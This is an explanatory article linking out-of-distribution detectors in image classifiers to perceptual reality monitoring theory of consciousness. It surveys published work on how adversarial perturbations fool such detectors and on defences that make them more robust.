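# Fooled out-of-distribution detectors and the errors of reality monitors

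## What do reality monitors and out-of-distribution detectors do?

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles a machine-learning model's training data. Engineers pair one with a classifier so that an unfamiliar case, such as an odd medical scan, goes to a person instead of receiving a confident wrong answer. A reality monitor estimates whether a perceptual signal comes from the present world, the perceiving system itself or noise. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM), the human brain contains such a monitor, and a perception is conscious when the monitor represents it as a reliable reflection of the present world.

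Reality monitors and out-of-distribution detectors can both make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when a detector classifies an outlier (an input from outside the training distribution) as familiar, or a reality monitor classifies an internal signal as real. A false rejection occurs when a detector classifies a familiar input as an outlier, or a reality monitor classifies a real stimulus as imagined or as noise.

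Suppose a classifier has learned to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images of animals and vehicles. Someone shows it a handwritten digit, and its out-of-distribution detector correctly rejects the digit as an outlier. They then add an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image computed to push the model's output in a chosen direction. The digit looks the same to a person, but the detector now accepts it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes attacks of this type, in which the attacker looks for a change that makes the classifier highly confident about an outlier. The size of the change, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 1. Some researchers test with ε = 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image, and *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method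 is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that even larger changes leave the images looking the same.

People can make reality-monitoring errors without an attacker to fool them. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, cite experiments in which participants were more likely to report seeing a target when it matched their mental imagery. If someone imagines a pattern while searching a screen for one, and reports seeing it when the screen shows none, they have mistaken something they imagined for something in the world.

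On paper both are false acceptances. Whether they are the same kind of mistake depends on what the two mechanisms do.

### A monitor for perception

PRM is a higher-order theory of consciousness. Defenders of these theories argue that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it, and that the subject is aware of the state by representing it. A first-order representation, such as "there is a red apple", is about the world, while a higher-order representation, such as "I am seeing a red apple", is about one of the system's own representations.

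The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed PRM. Closer To Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as saying that conscious perception requires a higher-order representation to the effect that a first-order one is "a reliable reflection of the external world right now". An automatic process that the person could not report, rather than a thought of theirs, attaches this to the sensory signal as what Lau calls a tag or label. The tag also acts as a gate that routes the signal to reasoning and decision. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, stresses that the higher-order part contains very little on this view, because the brain only marks its existing representation of the apple as current and reliable rather than representing the apple a second time.

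*The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, by the philosopher Matthias Michel, gives the fullest argument that a brain needs a reality monitor. It starts from the fact that neurons fire for many reasons other than the presence of what they usually signal. Some of the firing is noise. Cells that respond to faces can spontaneously reach the same firing rates that a real face produces. When people hold a set of objects in memory for ten seconds with nothing on the screen, researchers can still read the identities and locations of those objects from activity in visual areas. A person who expects a stimulus may also activate its representation before it appears. In none of these cases should the person believe that the face, the object or the stimulus is there. Michel concludes that similar neural signals must sometimes have different effects on belief, and that something between perception and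 cognition has to arrange this.

The argument establishes that a brain with self-generated sensory activity must do this job. That one dedicated mechanism does it, and that consciousness is involved, are further hypotheses of the theory that need separate evidence.

In Michel's account, many signals never reach the mechanism, called the discriminator, because they are too weak or too brief, or because they arise in cells with no pathway to it, such as those of the retina, which have no direct connection. The signals that do reach it have either an external cause or an internal one, and the internal ones are either noise or top-down activity such as imagery. The discriminator probably combines several cues to sort them. The most important may be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current activity exceeds its usual background level. Another is voluntary control, since a signal that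 changes with one's intentions is more likely to have an internal cause, although voluntary eye movements also change what one sees. A third is predictability, since involuntary internal signals tend to be less predictable than signals with an external cause.

Michel borrows the idea of a pointer from computer science to describe the output. A pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. If the representation of a red dot is stored at address 101, the output amounts to either "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". A belief-forming system that receives the first output can look up address 101 and find the representation of the red dot. The person is then strongly disposed to believe that a red dot is present, even after being told that there is none.

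Michel ties consciousness to this last step, so that a person consciously represents a feature when the discriminator sends the belief system a pointer to that representation. Butlin and colleagues summarise the theory slightly differently, saying that perceptual representations are conscious when the monitor identifies them as reliable. The difference matters for imagination. Someone who pictures a friend's face has a conscious experience without believing the friend is in the room, so being conscious can't simply be the same as being judged real. Butlin and colleagues offer the theory's defenders two replies. The monitor may classify imagery separately and so give it a different feel. Or imagery may weakly incline people to believe what they imagine, which would also explain why people who imagine a pattern report seeing it more often.

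Most of the evidence that a brain region does this sorting concerns the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Michel cites a 2017 study by Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo, who found that activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex differs between items in view and items held in memory. How well people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined correlates with the size of the paracingulate sulcus, a fold closer to the middle of the brain. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) summarises work by Dijkstra and colleagues in which the judgement "present or imagined" depended on signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, that higher regions monitor. These findings support the existence of a reality monitor, but do not establish whether its output makes a perception conscious or only informs what people report.

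### The discriminator as an idea from machine learning

Michel took the name "discriminator" from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce realistic data. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives real and artificial samples and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart better and adjusts the generator to make samples that are harder to tell from real ones.

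*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain may work in a similar way. In this model, the discriminator evaluates pairs of sensory data and possible causes. In some pairs, the data are real and the perceptual system infers their cause. In others, the system draws a possible cause from its own expectations and simulates the data that cause would produce. Gershman suggests that perceptual experience corresponds to the content that the discriminator has classified as real.

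Gershman uses the suggestion to explain a puzzle about wallpaper. A person in a papered bathroom seems to see the pattern in detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye resolves very little. The same person is sure that the paper continues behind their head but has no experience of seeing it there. They are confident about both areas, so confidence cannot explain why only one feels seen. On Gershman's account, the brain's simulation of what is at the edge of vision is good enough to pass the discriminator, but its simulation of what is behind the head is not.

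Gershman calls his discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative". He offers no new algorithm and leaves open which learning rules a real brain could use to train itself in this way. His paper is best read as a precise statement of what a reality monitor could be, along with some existing findings related to it. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) draws on both Lau and Gershman but proposes a different design, a "cognitive reality monitoring network" with no classifier of real and fake. The network measures how far the brain's top-down predictions and bottom-up estimates disagree, adds errors in predicting reward, and gives most weight to the internal models that fit the world best.

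### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution detectors come from a more practical tradition. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who were worried about classifiers that give wrong answers with high confidence.

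Almost every detector has two parts, a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. The score assigns a number to each input $x$, and here a higher number means a more familiar input. The detector accepts $x$ if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the score completely separates the inputs that should be accepted from those that should be rejected.

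For example, a detector might score 20 familiar inputs and 5 outliers. Seventeen of the familiar inputs score above 0.90, and the other three score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The outliers score 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. With the threshold at 0.70, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs (95%) and two of the five outliers (40%). That 40% is its FPR95, the percentage of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold lets in 95% of familiar inputs. A threshold of 0.86 would reject all five outliers, but it would also reject three familiar inputs.

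The other common measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots one error rate against the success rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random outlier. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that one can estimate it as the share of pairs that the score orders correctly, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. Seventeen familiar inputs score above every outlier, which gives 85 correct pairs, and the remaining three score above four, three and one outliers. The AUROC is therefore 93%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that outliers tend to score as more familiar than familiar inputs do.

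A detector can thus rank well and still accept two out of five outliers, so it helps to see both numbers. Comparisons between papers also depend on which group each paper treats as the target. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines FPR95 as above, whereas *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and measures the share of normal cases wrongly flagged. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it generally changes FPR95.

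### Two ways to score an input

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the classifier's own confidence. A classifier with $K$ classes computes a number $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad s(x) = \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x).$$

The score is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, it is about 0.94. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is about 0.51, so the detector would be more likely to treat that input as an outlier.

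The exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability, so the resulting probability is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling them from the noise was still 90%. The score is therefore useful for comparing inputs even when its absolute value is misleading. On CIFAR-10, with photographs of scenes as the outliers, the AUROC was 95%.

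Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked one step further back in the network. Before it computes its logits, a classifier converts the image into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features. Images of one class form a cloud in the space of possible features. Lee and colleagues compute the centre $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how far, and in which directions, the clouds spread. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

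$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

A Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the usual spread in that direction. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, and the clouds have a standard deviation of 2 along one and 0.5 along the other. A point 2 units from the centre scores −1 if it lies in the wide direction and −16 if it lies in the narrow one, because familiar images rarely fall that far from the centre in the narrow direction.

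A detector may use features rather than confidence because softmax measures which side of a boundary between classes an input falls on. An input can lie far out on the "cat" side, and so receive a high probability, even if no training images of cats lie near it. Measuring the distance to the nearest cloud catches such inputs if the clouds have the roughly Gaussian shape that the formula assumes.

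Lee and colleagues tested the scores on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers. They report the percentage of outliers rejected, and subtracting it from 100% gives FPR95.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, with a small step added to the input | 7.7% | 98.3% |
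| Mahalanobis, with the step and all layers combined | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Much of the gain comes from the added step. Before an image is scored, this step alters it slightly in the direction that raises its score, which widened the gap in scores between familiar inputs and outliers. An attacker can raise an outlier's score in the same way to get the detector to accept it.

### Why a detector looks like a reality monitor

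A list of criteria for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious links the two fields. Butlin and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers that includes Michel, assumed as a working hypothesis that the right computations suffice for consciousness, and drew fourteen "indicator properties" from the leading scientific theories. One of these, HOT-2, is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". It comes from PRM and a close relative, Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space theory, and expresses the main necessary condition for consciousness according to both.

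PRM's defenders require three further properties. HOT-1 is perception that is noisy or that the system can generate from the top down, which gives the monitor something to sort. HOT-3 is agency guided by a general system of beliefs, with a strong disposition to update them on the monitor's verdicts. HOT-4 is a smooth and sparse code in which similar qualities lie close together. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, and do not commit themselves to the theory. A later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), likewise presents the method as a way to inform one's degree of belief about particular systems.

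Their sketch of how an engineer could build HOT-2 explains the appeal of detectors. A first-order network turns sensory data into layers of representations. Second-order networks each read one layer and output the probability that its representation is accurate. The system can then tag a representation as "real" if that probability passes a threshold. The Mahalanobis detector works in nearly the same way. It reads the features of a classifier, computes one number per layer, combines the numbers and applies a threshold. Engineers have been building such detectors since 2018 without consciousness in mind.

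The resemblance is one of form and leaves two questions open. First, a detector's number measures closeness to a training set, while the number in the sketch is supposed to measure accuracy. These can differ, since an animal that nobody has photographed before is unfamiliar but real. Second, it is unclear whether a number computed *from* a representation is also a representation *of* it, as a higher-order theory requires. A thermostat's reading depends on the air in a room and is plausibly about that air. The wording of HOT-2 does not settle whether a distance in feature space is about the features in the same sense or is only one more quantity in the network.

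## How does a small perturbation fool a detector?

An adversarial perturbation can make a detector accept an input it should reject or reject one it should accept. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues, gives an example of each. In the first, the detector accepts a perturbed picture of a mailbox, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In the second, the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign, and a car that relies on the system might not stop.

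### Following the gradient

Attackers find the change by computing the gradient of the detector's score. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the score rises as one of those values increases. To make a detector accept an outlier, attackers raise every value whose number is positive and lower every value whose number is negative. To make it reject a familiar input, they do the opposite.

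Since ε limits each value separately, changing fewer values saves nothing, and a strong attack moves nearly all of them. In a deep network the gradient also changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore usually take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t \pm \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

The sign is plus for an outlier and minus for a familiar input. The step size is α, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient. Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent, or PGD.

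For detectors that use softmax confidence, Chen and colleagues base their perturbations on a quantity closely related to the score instead of the score itself. They change an outlier's pixels so that the classifier's probabilities concentrate on any single class, and a familiar input's pixels so that the probabilities move closer to equal across all classes.

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns attacks that change a classifier's label, for example from "cat" to "frog". An attack on a detector succeeds if it changes the detector's verdict, whatever the label. If the detector relies on the classifier's confidence, one perturbation can change both. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) perturbed outliers until a classifier assigned them to a chosen class with high confidence. In their illustration, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled ten outliers as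 trucks, ships, a frog and so on, with an average confidence of 0.53. After the perturbation, it labelled all ten as cats, with a confidence of 1.00. Detectors that caught close to 85% of ordinary outliers missed up to 99.8% of the perturbed ones.

### A linear example

It may seem odd that changes of a single brightness step could matter so much. A detector simple enough to work out by hand shows how they can. Let its score be a weighted sum of the pixel values:

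$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i$$

Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.1, with some positive and some negative, and ε is 1/255. Changing one value by this amount moves the score by about 0.0004. If the attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, all 3,072 contributions point the same way. If they choose the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of their number:

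$$\text{aligned: } 3072 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.2 \qquad\quad \text{random: } \sqrt{3072} \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.02$$

An outlier that scores 0.8 below the threshold ends up 0.4 above it after the aligned change, so the detector accepts it. A random change of the same size would have to land almost 37 standard deviations from its average to do this, which in practice never happens. The attack still works if only 2,556 of the 3,072 directions (83%) are right, but guessing gets about half of them right.

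*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this explanation, in which many tiny changes to the input "add up to one large change to the output". The advantage of an aligned change over a random one grows with the number of values in the input.

A linear score is not always this easy to fool. If an outlier scores 2 points below the threshold, the detector would still catch it after the attack at 1/255, which adds 1.2 to the score, but not after one at 2/255, which adds 2.4. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) mentions experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have adversarial examples. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small perturbation can be enough when the input's score is close to the boundary relative to the overall size of the weights.

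The textbook also compares the classifier's boundary with the true one, since a perturbation fools a classifier only if it moves the input across the classifier's boundary but not the true one. This can happen when the input lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, or when the two boundaries run at a large angle to each other. The same reasoning applies to a detector. If its score rose only as an image really became more like a photograph of an animal or vehicle, nobody could raise the score of a handwritten digit without visibly changing the digit.

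### How far the example carries over to deep networks

The linear example shows why a perturbation's direction matters. Random noise may barely affect a detector's output, while a perturbation of the same size that follows the gradient changes its decision. It also shows why an attack can be invisible, since no input value changes by more than ε.

The 2014 paper proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this proposal as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and the proposal assumes that an image and its perturbed version lie on the same piece. But in these tests they lay on different pieces, and the networks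 were more non-linear along the attacker's direction than along random ones.

Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to small pockets of input space that ordinary data almost never reach, or to patterns that help predict the class but that small perturbations can alter. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* supports the second explanation by citing work in which researchers trained a classifier only on adversarial examples. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, found no consensus on the cause. An attacker can use PGD without knowing the cause, because the method needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction over a short distance.

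### How much damage the attacks do

In 2020, Chen and colleagues measured how much such an attack degraded detectors. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 100 classes, and photographs of traffic signs. They tested each detector against six collections of outliers and averaged the results. The attack changed both familiar images and outliers, using ten steps and ε = 1/255.

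Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of miscellaneous images. ODIN rescales the logits and, like the Mahalanobis detector, slightly changes each input to raise its score before classifying it as in- or out-of-distribution.

| Familiar images | Detector | FPR95 before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 51.67% → 99.98% | 91.61% → 10.34% |
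| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 31.01% → 89.75% | 88.53% → 32.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 4.47% → 99.99% | 98.54% → 25.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17% → 99.02% | 98.55% → 34.29% |
| Traffic signs | Maximum softmax probability | 1.13% → 97.59% | 98.45% → 73.27% |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 1.31% → 100.00% | 98.29% → 70.45% |
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 0.02% → 25.85% | 99.92% → 96.09% |
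| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.02% → 14.14% | 99.92% → 97.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the best detector went from accepting about 4% of outliers to accepting 99%. Moving the threshold would have helped very little. For the softmax detector, the average of the two error rates was 50% even at the best possible threshold, the same as for a detector that accepts everything.

The traffic-sign detectors held up much better, especially the two with outlier exposure. The softmax detector's AUROC stayed at 73%, although its FPR95 rose to almost 98%. This can happen when the attack pushes a minority of familiar signs to very low scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar signs must then be so low that nearly every outlier passes too.

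A detector that does well on ordinary images can still do badly under attack. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and the softmax score on traffic signs both had an AUROC of about 98.5% before the attack, which reduced one to 25% and the other to 73%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an attacker's success depends on how far apart the scores are and how sharply they change when the pixels change.

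These attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's weights, which may be unrealistic for a commercial system. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack that uses only the score the detector returns. The attack estimates by trial how to change the image, with up to 20,000 steps per image and an ε of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC fell from 99.7% to 56.6% for a detector with outlier exposure and from 99.4% to 9.6% for another detector, SNGP. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can query the detector often enough.

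Recent scoring methods are still vulnerable. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked several of them on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD, raising the scores of outliers in one test and lowering the scores of familiar inputs in another. The table gives the AUROC for the softmax score and for fDBD, a 2024 method that estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes.

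| ε | Softmax, outliers pushed up | Softmax, familiar inputs pushed down | fDBD, outliers pushed up | fDBD, familiar inputs pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.81% | 68.44% | 69.51% | 76.23% |
| 4/255 | 25.06% | 48.73% | 43.52% | 58.89% |
| 8/255 | 3.76% | 27.89% | 17.86% | 35.54% |

The softmax score had a higher AUROC here at 2/255 than in Chen and colleagues' tests at 1/255, where it was about 10%. The networks and outliers differ, but a likely reason is that Chen and colleagues perturbed both familiar inputs and outliers, so each group's scores had to move only half as far. On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of outliers was easier than lowering those of familiar inputs, but with 100 classes this was not true of every detector.

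### What an AUROC of 4% means

With an AUROC of 3.76%, the softmax score still separates the two groups well, but in the wrong order. A random perturbed outlier scores higher than a random familiar photograph about 96% of the time, and the FPR95 is 99.99%.

In the earlier example with 20 familiar inputs and five outliers, an attacker who raised the scores of all five outliers above the highest score of any familiar input would lower the AUROC from 93% to zero without changing the detector.

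Reversing such a detector's rule to reject the highest scores would not repair it unless every outlier came from an attacker. Ordinary outliers still get low scores, so the reversed rule would accept them while rejecting the most typical familiar images. Rejecting only suspiciously high scores fails too, because an attacker can stop raising an outlier's score once it reaches the average for familiar images.

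### Changes that anyone can see

Yoon and colleagues also fooled detectors by changing the geometry or colour of outliers, without adding a hidden pattern to the pixels. For each outlier, they searched for the altered version that the detector scored as least like an outlier. The geometric search could rotate the image by up to 45 degrees, shift it by up to ten pixels, enlarge it by up to half or slant it. The colour search could change brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. People would notice many of these changes, but the image would still show the same thing, such as a house number.

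When CIFAR-10 supplied the familiar images, colour changes reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 99.3% to 48.4% on house numbers, even though the researchers had tuned it on a sample of house numbers. On photographs of faces, its AUROC fell from 79.6% to 6.4%. The detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence, whatever they showed. Geometric changes were more effective than colour changes against three detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes. The AUROC of one of these, GOOD, fell from 94.3% to 56.5% on house numbers. CSI, the most resistant detector, still had an AUROC of 94.0% under geometric changes and 99.2% under colour changes, probably because its training had included similar changes.

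Each search tried 2,000 steps and kept the worst result, so the figures don't measure the effect of a random tilt or change of lighting. They do show that the linear example covers only part of the problem, because the colour search had four settings to adjust and the geometric search five, and neither could combine thousands of separately chosen, invisible changes. The scores they exploited depended on colour or position in ways that had little to do with what was in the image.

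### When is a detector's verdict a mistake?

Counting a detector's errors under attack requires deciding whether each perturbed image is an outlier or a familiar input. Chen and colleagues assume that a change too small to alter what an image shows cannot turn one into the other. A perturbed digit is still a digit, so a detector of animals and vehicles makes a false acceptance if it lets the digit through.

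Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject a familiar image that someone has perturbed to fool the *classifier*. Chen and colleagues argue that a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat is still familiar when the classifier labels it a frog, so the detector should accept it. As evidence, they perturbed images in this way at 1/255 and measured how often nine detectors rejected them. Rejection rates ranged from 4% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and from almost zero to 8% on the collection with 100 classes. At the threshold they used, a detector rejects 5% of ordinary familiar images. They concluded that the perturbed images are closer to familiar inputs than to outliers.

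This is weak evidence, since it relies on detectors that the same paper had shown to be easy to fool. A confidence-based detector would also reject few images if the attack made the classifier confident in the wrong answer. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found this effect. When the softmax score had to separate clean images from images perturbed to fool the classifier, its AUROC was 37% at 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255, which means it usually rated the perturbed images as more familiar than the clean ones. The Mahalanobis score reached 88% at 8/255, so the perturbation had left a trace that confidence did not reveal.

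Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, take the opposite view and expect a robust detector to flag such images. They attacked only the classifiers and tested 16 detectors that engineers can add to a classifier after training. They judged all 16 inadequate, though two based on the Mahalanobis distance had partial success. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of these two separated clean images from PGD-perturbed ones with an AUROC of 99.95%, compared with 4.08% for the softmax score. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to switch the label, the same Mahalanobis detector fell to 49.18%, no better than guessing.

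Lorenz and colleagues argue that these images should count as something to detect because of how the classifier processes them. They used Grad-CAM to map the regions of an image that contribute most to the classifier's decision, and found that attacks often changed the map, though attacks that used DeepFool often left it almost unchanged. They concede that the images are perturbed versions of familiar data and do not come from a completely different distribution. Whether to count them is still an open question in current work. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a new detector, includes adversarial examples among the shifts the detector should detect.

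The two sides want a detector for different purposes. One wants to know whether an image shows the kind of thing the classifier was built to sort, and a photograph of a cat does, even after it is perturbed. The other wants to know whether to trust the classifier's answer, and "frog" is an answer it shouldn't trust. The purpose also affects how to interpret attacks that lower the scores of familiar inputs. When Chen and colleagues make the classifier's probabilities more equal, its answer becomes much less useful, and someone who wants to know whether to trust that answer may welcome the rejection. Attacks that raise the scores of outliers don't have this ambiguity, because a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label for a handwritten digit.

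The second purpose is the one that matters for a reality monitor of the kind Butlin and colleagues sketched. If the first-order network represents a cat as a frog, the monitor should give that representation a low probability of being accurate, even if the photograph is familiar.

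## Can detectors be made resistant to such perturbations?

Researchers can make detectors much more resistant to adversarial perturbations, but the detectors usually then perform somewhat worse on ordinary images. They have tried training on perturbed images, scoring many noisy copies of each input, and proving a limit on how far any perturbation can move the score. The results help determine whether the weakness is specific to particular detectors or common to all detectors that rely on learned features.

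### Training on perturbed images

The most direct defence is to attack the network while it is still learning. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen and colleagues propose a method of this kind called ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure). It looks for the network weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(k\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

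The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over training images. In the first term, $x$ is a familiar image with the correct label $y$, and the inner maximum is reached by the perturbation δ that most reduces the probability of that label. In the second term, $x$ is an outlier, for which the ideal output gives all $K$ classes the same probability, and the inner maximum is reached by the perturbation that moves the output furthest from this. Training alternates between finding such perturbations with PGD and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the resulting loss. The coefficient λ, here 0.5, sets how much the outliers count.

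On CIFAR-10, ALOE combined with ODIN had an AUROC of 98.55% on ordinary images and 92.69% under attack at 1/255. Outlier exposure with ODIN did equally well on ordinary images, but the same attack reduced its AUROC to 34.29%. Both halves of ALOE's training objective contributed to this robustness. Without ODIN, AUROC under attack was 66.73% after training on perturbed familiar images alone, 78.39% when unperturbed outliers were added, and 91.26% when the outliers were perturbed too.

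These figures look less reassuring when someone has to choose a threshold. Under attack, ALOE with ODIN still had an FPR95 of 42%. With 100 classes, the FPR95 was 88.5%, and the AUROC fell from 85.75% to 66.61%. The same training method worked much better on traffic signs, where the FPR95 was only 0.7%.

### The re-test at 8/255

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained the earlier defences to withstand perturbations of 8/255, then attacked them with perturbations of that size. They also aimed the attack at the detector's score, which some earlier tests had not done. One defence, OSAD, had an AUROC of 81% when the attack targeted the classifier and 54% when it targeted the detector.

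The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight collections of outliers. The vision transformer is a large network with no defence. HAT trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images but loses less accuracy than such training usually does. OpenMax is an alternative to the softmax score.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
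| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained discriminator | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attack changed both groups, every earlier defence did worse than chance. This is a severe test, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues say in an appendix that attacking one group at a time is more realistic. When only one group is attacked, several earlier defences, including ALOE and HAT, stay above 50%, but they still lose much of their ability to separate the groups. They also do worse on ordinary images.

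The last row is the method that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). It borrows the two competing networks of a GAN, but its generator $G$ produces artificial features instead of images. A separate network $f$, which HAT has already trained, extracts features from real images. The discriminator $D$ then estimates the probability that a set of features comes from a familiar image:

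$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

The first term rewards the discriminator for giving familiar images a high probability, and the second for giving real outliers a low probability, even after the most damaging perturbation. The third rewards it for recognising as artificial the features that the generator produces from random numbers $z$. With α = 0.5, real and generated outliers are weighted equally.

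Azizmalayeri and colleagues had only photographs of food as real outliers for training, so they used a generator to try to cover a wider range. They did not perturb the generator's output, because the generator already learns to fool the discriminator. When they tried perturbing that output as well, the AUROC under attack fell.

ATD does much better than the earlier defences, and a stronger combination of four attacks lowered its AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. With 100 classes, its AUROC was 87.7% on ordinary images and 55.3% when both groups were attacked. Its protection also depends on the outliers. With both groups attacked, the CIFAR-10 version had an AUROC of 90% against handwritten digits but only 38% against CIFAR-100's photographs, which show other animals and everyday objects.

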